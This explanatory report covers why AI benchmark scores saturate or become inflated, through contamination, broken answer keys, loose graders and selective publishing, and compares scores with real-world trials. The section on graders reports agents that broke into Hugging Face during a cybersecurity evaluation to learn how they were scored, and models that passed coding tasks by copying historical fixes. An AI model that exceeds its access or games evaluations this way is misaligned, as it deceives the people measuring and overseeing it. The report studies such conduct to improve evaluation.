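No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why, using 160 runs by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. They often identified what an action did but failed to work out how the game worked. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 identified that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the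 container before pouring. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, such as Tetris and Breakout.

Scores then rose within months.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | no result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | no result |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
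| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In July, when the record was 7.8%, Alberto extrapolated the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and expected saturation by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra, run with OpenAI's own settings, reached saturation in about two months.

Whether ARC-AGI-3 has saturated depends on the harness. The table's two columns differ in what information a model retains between actions. Under the standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes. The developers' settings also preserve its hidden reasoning and summarise long conversations. The last four models in the table score within 2.5 points of one another with the developers' settings but up to 31 points apart under the standard harness, and their order changes. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the standard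 harness but trails it by about 2 points when each model uses its developer's settings.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts as fair the general settings that a developer offers to all its customers, but rejects harnesses that someone designed for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. Opus 4.6's results are good evidence for this distinction. With a hand-crafted harness, it scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

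High scores on the 25 public games are also weak evidence, because anyone building a harness can study those games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness that reached 100% on them for $2,986 in July. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% by having it write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happened in the game. They also reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, so some of the increase comes from second attempts.

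GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is stronger evidence because it was achieved with general settings on games the foundation has not published. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use OpenAI's settings. That objection mattered more in September, before models from Google and Anthropic passed 97% with their own settings.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's run with the standard harness cost $26,098 and its best run with OpenAI's settings cost $18,817, or about $475 and $342 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Switching reasoning off under the standard harness raised the cost to $49,791, presumably because the model needed many more actions. Astra scored 35.2% in that run.

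The foundation had wrongly expected that people would still need fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games. With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. The median person is a lower bar than the second-best of ten players, but the margin is large.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people may one day see roughly this period, and perhaps this model, as the creation of AGI. ARC Prize calls the model a step change but does not call it AGI. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is open-ended. According to Faisal, a fourth version planned for early 2027 will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

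The foundation's stated aim is to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so each version has to concentrate on what current models can't do. A critic could call this moving the goalposts, and it also limits what a low score can show. The 0.37% at launch revealed a weakness in models that were already strong at mathematics and programming, but it was a poor estimate of how close they were to human intelligence overall.

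### A measure of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. They examined 60 text-based benchmarks, and for each they calculated an index from the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two models, and m is the effective number of questions. If the gap is zero, S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, S falls toward 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is 0.7 or above and very high when it is 0.9 or above. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

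The result depends heavily on m. By default, Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of questions. Otherwise the largest benchmarks would dominate the results, since some have a few dozen questions and others have hundreds of thousands. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 87%.

| Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | S |
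|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (the default) | 8.0 points | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 (the full count) | 1.4 points | 2.1 | 0.01 |

The same two scores therefore indicate high saturation or almost none, depending on the count used. The full count is closer to ordinary statistical practice, and even 1.4 points may be too much, since both models answer the same questions and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. But the full count ignores variation from settings and repeated runs. The default makes some allowance for this variation, but the allowance is too large. Under the default, Humanity's Last Exam has an R of only 1.23, so its first and fifth models would be indistinguishable by the usual 95% standard, although they are 11.4 points apart on 2,500 questions. With the full count, R would be about 8.7.

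Akhtar and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. Both versions rank the benchmarks by saturation in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stay at the same level on the five-level saturation scale. The index is therefore safer for comparing how saturated tests are than for claiming that about half of all tests are saturated.

The formula also has no term for closeness to the ceiling, even though the definition requires it. Akhtar and colleagues substitute the best observed score for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling by assumption. If five models scored between 29% and 30% on 1,000 questions, S would be 0.99. The same gap between models also produces a lower S near 100%, because scores there have smaller standard errors. With a 3-point gap, S is 0.94 for scores of 50% and 47%, but 0.55 for 99% and 96%.

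The 29 benchmarks include some where the top models score close to 100% and others where their scores are bunched together well below that. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and S is 0.92. On LiveBench, which replaces its questions regularly, S is even higher, at 0.99, but the best model scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call the LiveBench case stagnation, since better models could still spread the scores out again.

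### Age, size and secrecy

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, with high or very high saturation in 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and size had the most consistent effects when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. The sample may understate the effect of age. It favours benchmarks that developers still report and that have current leaderboards, so it probably leaves out old tests that everyone abandoned as too easy.

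Benchmarks with more questions had lower saturation, partly because the saturation index, S, depends on the number of questions. For the same two scores, 90% and 87%, S is 0.96 on a test with 100 questions, 0.87 with 1,000 and 0.64 with 10,000. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, but the finding doesn't show that models' scores converge more slowly on them.

Many benchmark designers keep their questions secret to delay saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that this works and advise designers not to rely on it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show whether secrecy helps. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, we would expect one saturated test among those four instead of two, and chance could easily produce that difference.

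The evidence on answer format is stronger because the groups were similar in size and age. The 28 benchmarks with fixed options were about as saturated as the 31 with free answers. Tests in several languages looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. Five models have since tied at 98.5% on one of these, ARC-AGI, so expert writing may delay saturation without preventing it.

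### Why scores come together

Sometimes a benchmark saturates because models have learned to do the task. That is good news, and a harder version is needed only to compare systems. FrontierMath is a fairly clear example, because the same generation of models has also proved new results. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Models couldn't have copied that proof from their training data, so their high scores on research mathematics are easier to believe.

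Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also make top scores cluster. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, every system that answers all the questions correctly will score about 97%. A system that scores higher has probably reproduced some of the errors. Such a ceiling could explain why five models from three companies all scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, though they may all have failed the same hard puzzle.

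Developers also optimise for well-known tests, even without access to the questions. They can train a model on similar problems and choose the version that does best. Claude Opus 5 may be an example. It was the first leading model whose developers could have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 from early on, and it roughly quadrupled the record score. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

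Ning says this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The two benchmarks may also differ in difficulty, in which case equal progress would produce unequal score gains. Anthropic has not explained the result. If targeted training was the reason, the gain in ability is real but narrower than the ARC-AGI-3 score suggests.

The last cause is that designers choose questions near the limit of current ability, because a test can't rank models if they all fail completely or all pass. Models then need only moderate progress to reach the top of the scale, especially if the questions are similar in difficulty.

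Some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, go further and keep only questions that current models get wrong. This makes the first scores too low, so early gains are partly an artefact of the selection. Suppose a model has no chance on 50 of 100 candidate questions and a 60% chance on each of the others. If the designers test it once on every question and keep the ones it misses, they keep the 50 impossible questions and about 20 of the others. The model has scored 0% on these 70 questions, but if it takes the test again, it should get about 12 right, or 17%, without having improved.

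These causes can operate together, and a leaderboard shows only their combined effect. New questions of the same kind and difficulty can help tell the causes apart, because a model that has mastered the task will do as well on them as on the old ones, while a model that memorised the old ones will do worse. Training aimed at the format is harder to detect because it also helps on new questions in that format. Detecting it requires problems that test the same ability in a different format.

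### Renewed, adversarial and open-ended tests

Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions makes memorised answers useless, but the top models can still score close together. LiveBench has the highest saturation index of the five cases that Akhtar and colleagues describe in detail. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that also adds new problems over time, has an index of 0.77. Changing the questions also makes scores from different years hard to compare, as with the Artificial Analysis index. The problem is worse for the ARC series, because version 2 measured accuracy on puzzles and version 3 measures efficiency in games.

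In adversarial tests, people write questions that current models get wrong, and write new ones as the models improve. Akhtar and colleagues cite Dynabench, a platform for collecting such questions, as an example of a design that resists saturation. This method should keep a test difficult, but it can distort the ranking. If the writers target one model's weaknesses, that model will score close to zero, while an equally capable model with different weaknesses will do better. Writers can reduce this bias by testing each question on several models from different developers, though models that weren't used to select the questions will still have an advantage.

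Open-ended tests use problems that no one has solved. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The benchmark has no stored answers that could be wrong or leak into training data. However, someone could mistranslate a problem into Lean, and a system might then solve an easier problem than the one Erdős posed.

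Unsolved problems are less useful for measuring how far apart systems are, because nobody knows how hard each problem is. Two systems that each solve five may have solved problems of very different difficulty. Scores could also stay near zero for a long time or jump suddenly, and once someone publishes a solution, later systems can learn it from their training data. Testing on unsolved problems also requires a reliable way to check new answers, which exists in mathematics but not for business plans or historical arguments.

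Some tests could take longer to saturate if their scores kept rising past the human level. ARC-AGI-3 caps the score for each level at 1, so a model that needs half as many actions as the human reference scores no higher than one that needs the same number. The raw action counts would still separate the two. Cost can also separate systems with equal scores, as it did when the price of scoring about 90% on ARC-AGI-1 fell from thousands of dollars per puzzle to less than $12. Neither action counts nor cost would show whether a system can handle harder games.

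Adding questions to a benchmark helps when the top models' scores differ by less than the test can detect. Distinguishing scores of 98% and 99% with 95% confidence takes about 1,100 questions, and GPQA Diamond has 198. Adding questions works only if fewer than about 1% of the answers in the key are wrong. Otherwise, the designers would do better to correct the existing questions before adding new ones.

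## Experiments and audits that check whether scores are inflated

A model that has mastered school arithmetic should do as well on new problems as on published ones. Researchers therefore look for inflated scores by writing a second test of the same skill and comparing the results. They also check each question in existing tests for errors in the answer key and for graders that accept bad work or reject good work.

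### New questions for an old skill

The GSM8K problems and their solutions have been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on them. To see how much this mattered, Zhang, Da and colleagues (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

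The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then tested people to check that the sets were comparable. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two models too old to have been trained on GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets.

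Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that scores around 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain the largest drops. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop.

Memorisation explains part of the pattern. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on, and models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But the Llemma models, whose training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, had almost no drop. Another model had one of the largest drops although it assigned the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have raised its score indirectly, for example by training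 on very similar problems or by keeping the version that did best on the test. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which is consistent with Goodhart's law.

Even so, the affected models could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the problems, none of which it could have seen.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers, which gave 5,000 questions. A harder version added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows results for seven of the 25 models tested.

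| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In one question with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models of the time imitated reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

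That conclusion was too strong for the evidence. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with new names and numbers on 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact. But a score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and Phi-3 mini's drop was only 4.3. Writing more variants doesn't reduce this error, because there are still only 100 originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant if this error is included, but they defend their assumptions.

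Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the old ones, which accounted for half of the significant drops. Some models may therefore have set up the problem correctly but failed at the multiplication. Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop with any of four other prompt formats. Two of these formats had the model write a short program to do the arithmetic.

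A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and most of the original 25 models did worse on the new questions. But all the models took the same questions, so larger numbers in those questions could have lowered many scores at once. GSM1k is better evidence of inflation because it matched the size of the answers and had twelve times as many independent problems.

### What a drop in scores can show

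A simple calculation shows why the strongest models had the smallest drops. Suppose that a model can solve a share a of problems by its own ability, and has also memorised the answers to a randomly chosen share c of the published ones. Memorised answers raise its score only on problems it would otherwise have got wrong, so

score on the published test = a + c × (1 − a)

drop on the new test = c × (1 − a)

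If c is 25%, a model that can solve 60% of new problems scores 70% on the published test and drops 10 points on the new one. A model that can solve 96% of new problems drops only 1 point, although it has memorised just as much. The small drops among leading models in 2024 therefore show that memorisation added little to their scores, but not that their training data was clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. The company seems unlikely to have removed test questions from that model's training data alone, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that stronger models had learned the skill.

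Paraphrasing a question and changing its numbers test for different problems. A model that has memorised 190 as the answer to the kiwi problem can still answer correctly after a paraphrase, but not after the numbers change. Paraphrasing tests whether the model depends on exact wording. Neither kind of rewording removes the effects of evaluation awareness, since a reworded test still looks like a test.

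In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) applied changes of increasing severity to the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. Six kinds of change, including paraphrases, typing errors, odd formatting and irrelevant sentences, left the answer the same. A seventh made the question impossible to answer, and the model was supposed to say so. After removing faulty items, Golsefid gave the remaining 4,473 tests to four models: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4 mini.

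The stronger models performed well despite paraphrases, typing errors and formatting changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled extra context that caused GPT-4o mini to make mistakes. All four models reliably identified missing information, but they usually calculated an answer even when the question rested on an impossible premise. They also did badly when someone added instructions that conflicted with the problem, such as a supposed order from an administrator. That result is weak evidence about mathematical ability, because a model that follows the added instruction may still be able to solve the problem.

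Programming tests have shown larger differences. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), Riddell, Ni and Cohan reported in 2024 that, on two popular coding tests, models did 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar. But problems with many similar versions online also tend to be common and simple, so they may have been easier anyway.

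These experiments cover models from 2025 or earlier. For the leading systems of late 2026, the best comparable evidence is their success on the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games and on previously unproved theorems. That success doesn't show that any particular score on an old public test is accurate.

### Evidence of validity and errors in the answer key

A benchmark that no model has ever seen can still be a poor measure of the quality it is named after, or have wrong answers in its key.

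Bean and colleagues examined whether the designers of 445 benchmarks had checked for such problems. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the design reflects what users want could count. About a third compared models with people, and a similar share compared results with a more realistic setting. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, which readers need to tell whether a 2-point lead is more than luck.

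These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024. A benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid, but a buyer or regulator who relies on it has to take that on trust.

Errors in the answer key are easier to measure. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of the test's questions contain an error, such as a wrong key, two correct options or no correct option. In virology, 57% did. The leading models all scored 88% or 89% in mid-2024, so faulty questions accounted for a large part of the gap between their scores and 100%.

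Humanity's Last Exam seems to have more errors than MMLU. The research organisation FutureHouse reported in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers ran their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Reviewers can reasonably disagree at the edge of a field, which may explain some of the difference, but both rates are several times MMLU's average.

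The way the exam's makers chose questions probably contributed. They kept only questions that leading models got wrong, and a model that reasons correctly will nearly always be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key and models can solve 80% of the other 950, all 50 faulty questions pass the filter, but only 190 sound ones do. The error rate rises from 5% to 21%. This filter concentrates errors more strongly as models improve, so a test built this way then needs more checking.

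### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of AI programming for about 18 months. Its history includes both faulty grading and contamination. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the problem by changing the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

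Many of these tasks turned out to be vague or to have unfair tests. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this smaller set as a more reliable measure. Developers then reported scores on it in nearly every major model release.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asks whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. The company took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

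- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task never mentioned. One task asks for a tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests only run if the solution contains a function called `get_annotation`. A working solution that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests come from a change that fixed three.
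- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best model. The audit also provides little evidence about tests that are too easy to pass, because tasks with such tests are more likely to be among the 362 it left out.

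Contamination added to the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the idea that this parameter might have been added in a specific later version of the software, so its training data evidently contained information about the real fix. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had improved over the previous six months.

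OpenAI then checked whether other companies' models had seen the solutions too. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, while a judge model looked for details they could only have remembered. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so another judge checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini reproduced one fix, including line numbers, from little more than the task's identification number. These examples prove that the models had seen some of this material, but OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could do this for, so the total effect on scores is unknown.

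OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 longer tasks from 41 projects. Some tasks come from start-ups' private code. The public ones come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Scale Labs argues on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page that this makes AI companies less likely to train on them. GPT-5 had the highest initial score, 23.3%.

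The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks reached 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, starting with an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the full set, and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation of the benchmark. An earlier, separate audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks could not be solved as written.

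If 27.4% of tasks are broken, as OpenAI's audit indicates, a model that solves every sound task and no broken one scores 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' stricter count. Some of these had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, the model may have guessed what the hidden tests required, or remembered it.

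The same figures show that broken tasks can't account for all the progress. The best score rose by 57 points, but going from failing every broken task to passing every one would add at most 34. At least 23 points must therefore come from sound tasks, where the possible explanations are better programming, better harnesses and memorised solutions.

OpenAI did not name a public successor. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the record of past changes to a project's code. AI companies have begun to report results on their own private tests. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. Outsiders can't check such tests for the faults that OpenAI found in the public ones.

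Ganhotra also objects that OpenAI published neither audit's verdicts on individual tasks, so other people can't recalculate the scores without the broken tasks. He proposes that every leaderboard should list its audits and known leaks and give a second score on the cleaner tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes a broader case for publishing each model's answer to each question. Individual results would show whether a model that scored 80% failed the impossible tasks or passed them from memory, which can't be determined from the total.

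### Choosing which result to publish

A developer can inflate its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, which rates models by people's votes. The site's operator, LMArena, let companies test unreleased models privately. According to the paper, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

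Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each one's rating has a standard error of 8 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 2 standard errors, or 16 points, above the versions' true level, while a company that tests only one version gets a rating without this upward bias.

The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open models together had received about 30%. This data is useful for training. In one of the paper's experiments, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

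LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its simulation of the selection effect was flawed. It said that versions of a model really do differ, and compared the paper's argument to saying that the best shooter in a basketball league is just an average player who got lucky. LMArena also said that choosing the version people prefer is a legitimate use of testing, that any company could submit more models, and that it publishes a rating only for the model a company releases.

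The reply is right that some of the advantage is real, and new votes after release can reduce the part that comes from luck. If private testing supplied a quarter of a model's eventual votes, the 16-point bonus would shrink to 4 points. But new votes don't correct for a version that suits Arena voters especially well, because the same kind of people cast them. Llama 4 is an example of this risk. LMArena said in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was customised to appeal to human voters.

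### Graders that accept unsolved tasks

When a model works as an agent, the grader usually can't compare its work with a single right answer, so it checks something easier to measure, such as whether a set of tests passes or a database ends up in the expected state. If that check doesn't fully match the task, the model can earn credit without doing what the tester wanted.

A system can sometimes pass a benchmark task by accident. If a customer demands a refund that an airline's rules forbid, the right outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing will also produce. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks. Do-nothing agents passed 38% of the airline tasks in one of them. A score of 60% on those tasks is much less impressive than it sounds, because it covers only 22 of the 62 points that an idle agent would miss, or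 about 35%.

The audit found faults in the tasks of seven of the ten benchmarks and in how seven of them judged outcomes. Some benchmarks use another language model as the judge, and these judges sometimes made arithmetic errors. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 did not report a measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. This correction matters because two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time.

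A capable agent can also find gaps that the designers overlooked. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models that copied fixes from a project's history passed the tests without showing that they could write the fixes themselves. METR reported in August 2026 that agents which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Better graders reduce this problem, but a score from a long agent task is hard to interpret unless someone has read at least a sample of what the agent did.

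### Errors that lower scores

Many of the same faults make models look worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the standard settings for their GSM8K and GSM1k tests cut off every answer after 256 tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce. Some models had not finished their working by then, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,000. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that a better harness and higher token limits in February 2026 significantly improved the same models' results, so the earlier scores had partly reflected the harness and limits.

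Simulated customers can make an agent's score too high or too low. Caban cites an experiment with online shopping tasks in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with real people, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

A small model of a faulty benchmark shows how these errors combine. Let r be the share of tasks whose tests reject every valid solution, and l the share whose tests accept anything. A model that can do a share a of all tasks then scores

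score = (1 − r − l) × a + l

With r = 10% and l = 5%, a model that can do 80% of tasks scores 73%, and one that can do 40% scores 39%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 34. A model that can do only 20% of tasks scores 22%, which is 2 points too high. Faults of this kind mostly hide differences between good models, so they can make progress seem to stall when it has not.

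Contamination changes this, because it affects some models more than others. Suppose a second model can also do 80% of tasks, but has seen the original fixes and remembers the required names for half of the tasks with unfair tests. It scores 77% instead of 73%, which gives it a clear lead on the leaderboard even though it is no better at programming. SWE-bench Verified had both unfair tests and exposure to the solutions, so a lead of a few points was poor evidence that one model was better at programming.

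## Comparisons of test scores with real work

A benchmark with sound questions, a correct answer key and no contamination can still mislead people about how useful a system will be. Judging how useful a system is also takes evidence from outside the test, which researchers have gathered through randomised trials, graded samples of paid work and records of everyday use.

In a randomised trial, people do some tasks with AI and others without, and the tasks are randomly assigned. This is the best way to tell whether AI made a difference, but trials are slow and small. In a graded sample, AI systems attempt jobs that professionals have already done, and judges compare the results. Many systems can attempt the same jobs, but they work without the people who would normally direct and correct the systems. Records of how customers use AI cover millions of tasks, but customers choose the tasks, and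 nobody knows how the work would have gone without AI.

### Trials with software developers

From February to June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

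Benchmark scores did not predict this result. Soon after the trial, the best model could solve about 75% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But that benchmark only checks whether code passes hidden tests, while the trial measured all of a developer's time, including the time spent writing instructions, waiting, and checking and repairing the code. METR (2025) cautions that the result covers only early-2025 tools in one setting. People who know a project well probably gain less from AI help than newcomers do.

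METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. Negative numbers in the table mean that AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

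METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part for that reason, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

Leaving a few tasks out of a study can greatly change its result. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that would each take 2 hours without AI, and AI shortens each by 5%. She also has two tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI but 2 hours with it. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts her time from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%. If she leaves out the two long tasks, the study will measure a saving of 5%. One participant described avoiding tasks of this kind.

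The measurements had other problems. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some gave up on tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned that way.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. An increase is consistent with the rise in coding scores, but neither trial compared models with different scores, so they can't show how much time a given gain in points would save.

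### Two samples of paid work

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers many kinds of office work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how OpenAI built it. The company started with the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output and picked 44 occupations in which people work largely on computers. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet while following international health standards. Professionals took about 7 hours per task on average.

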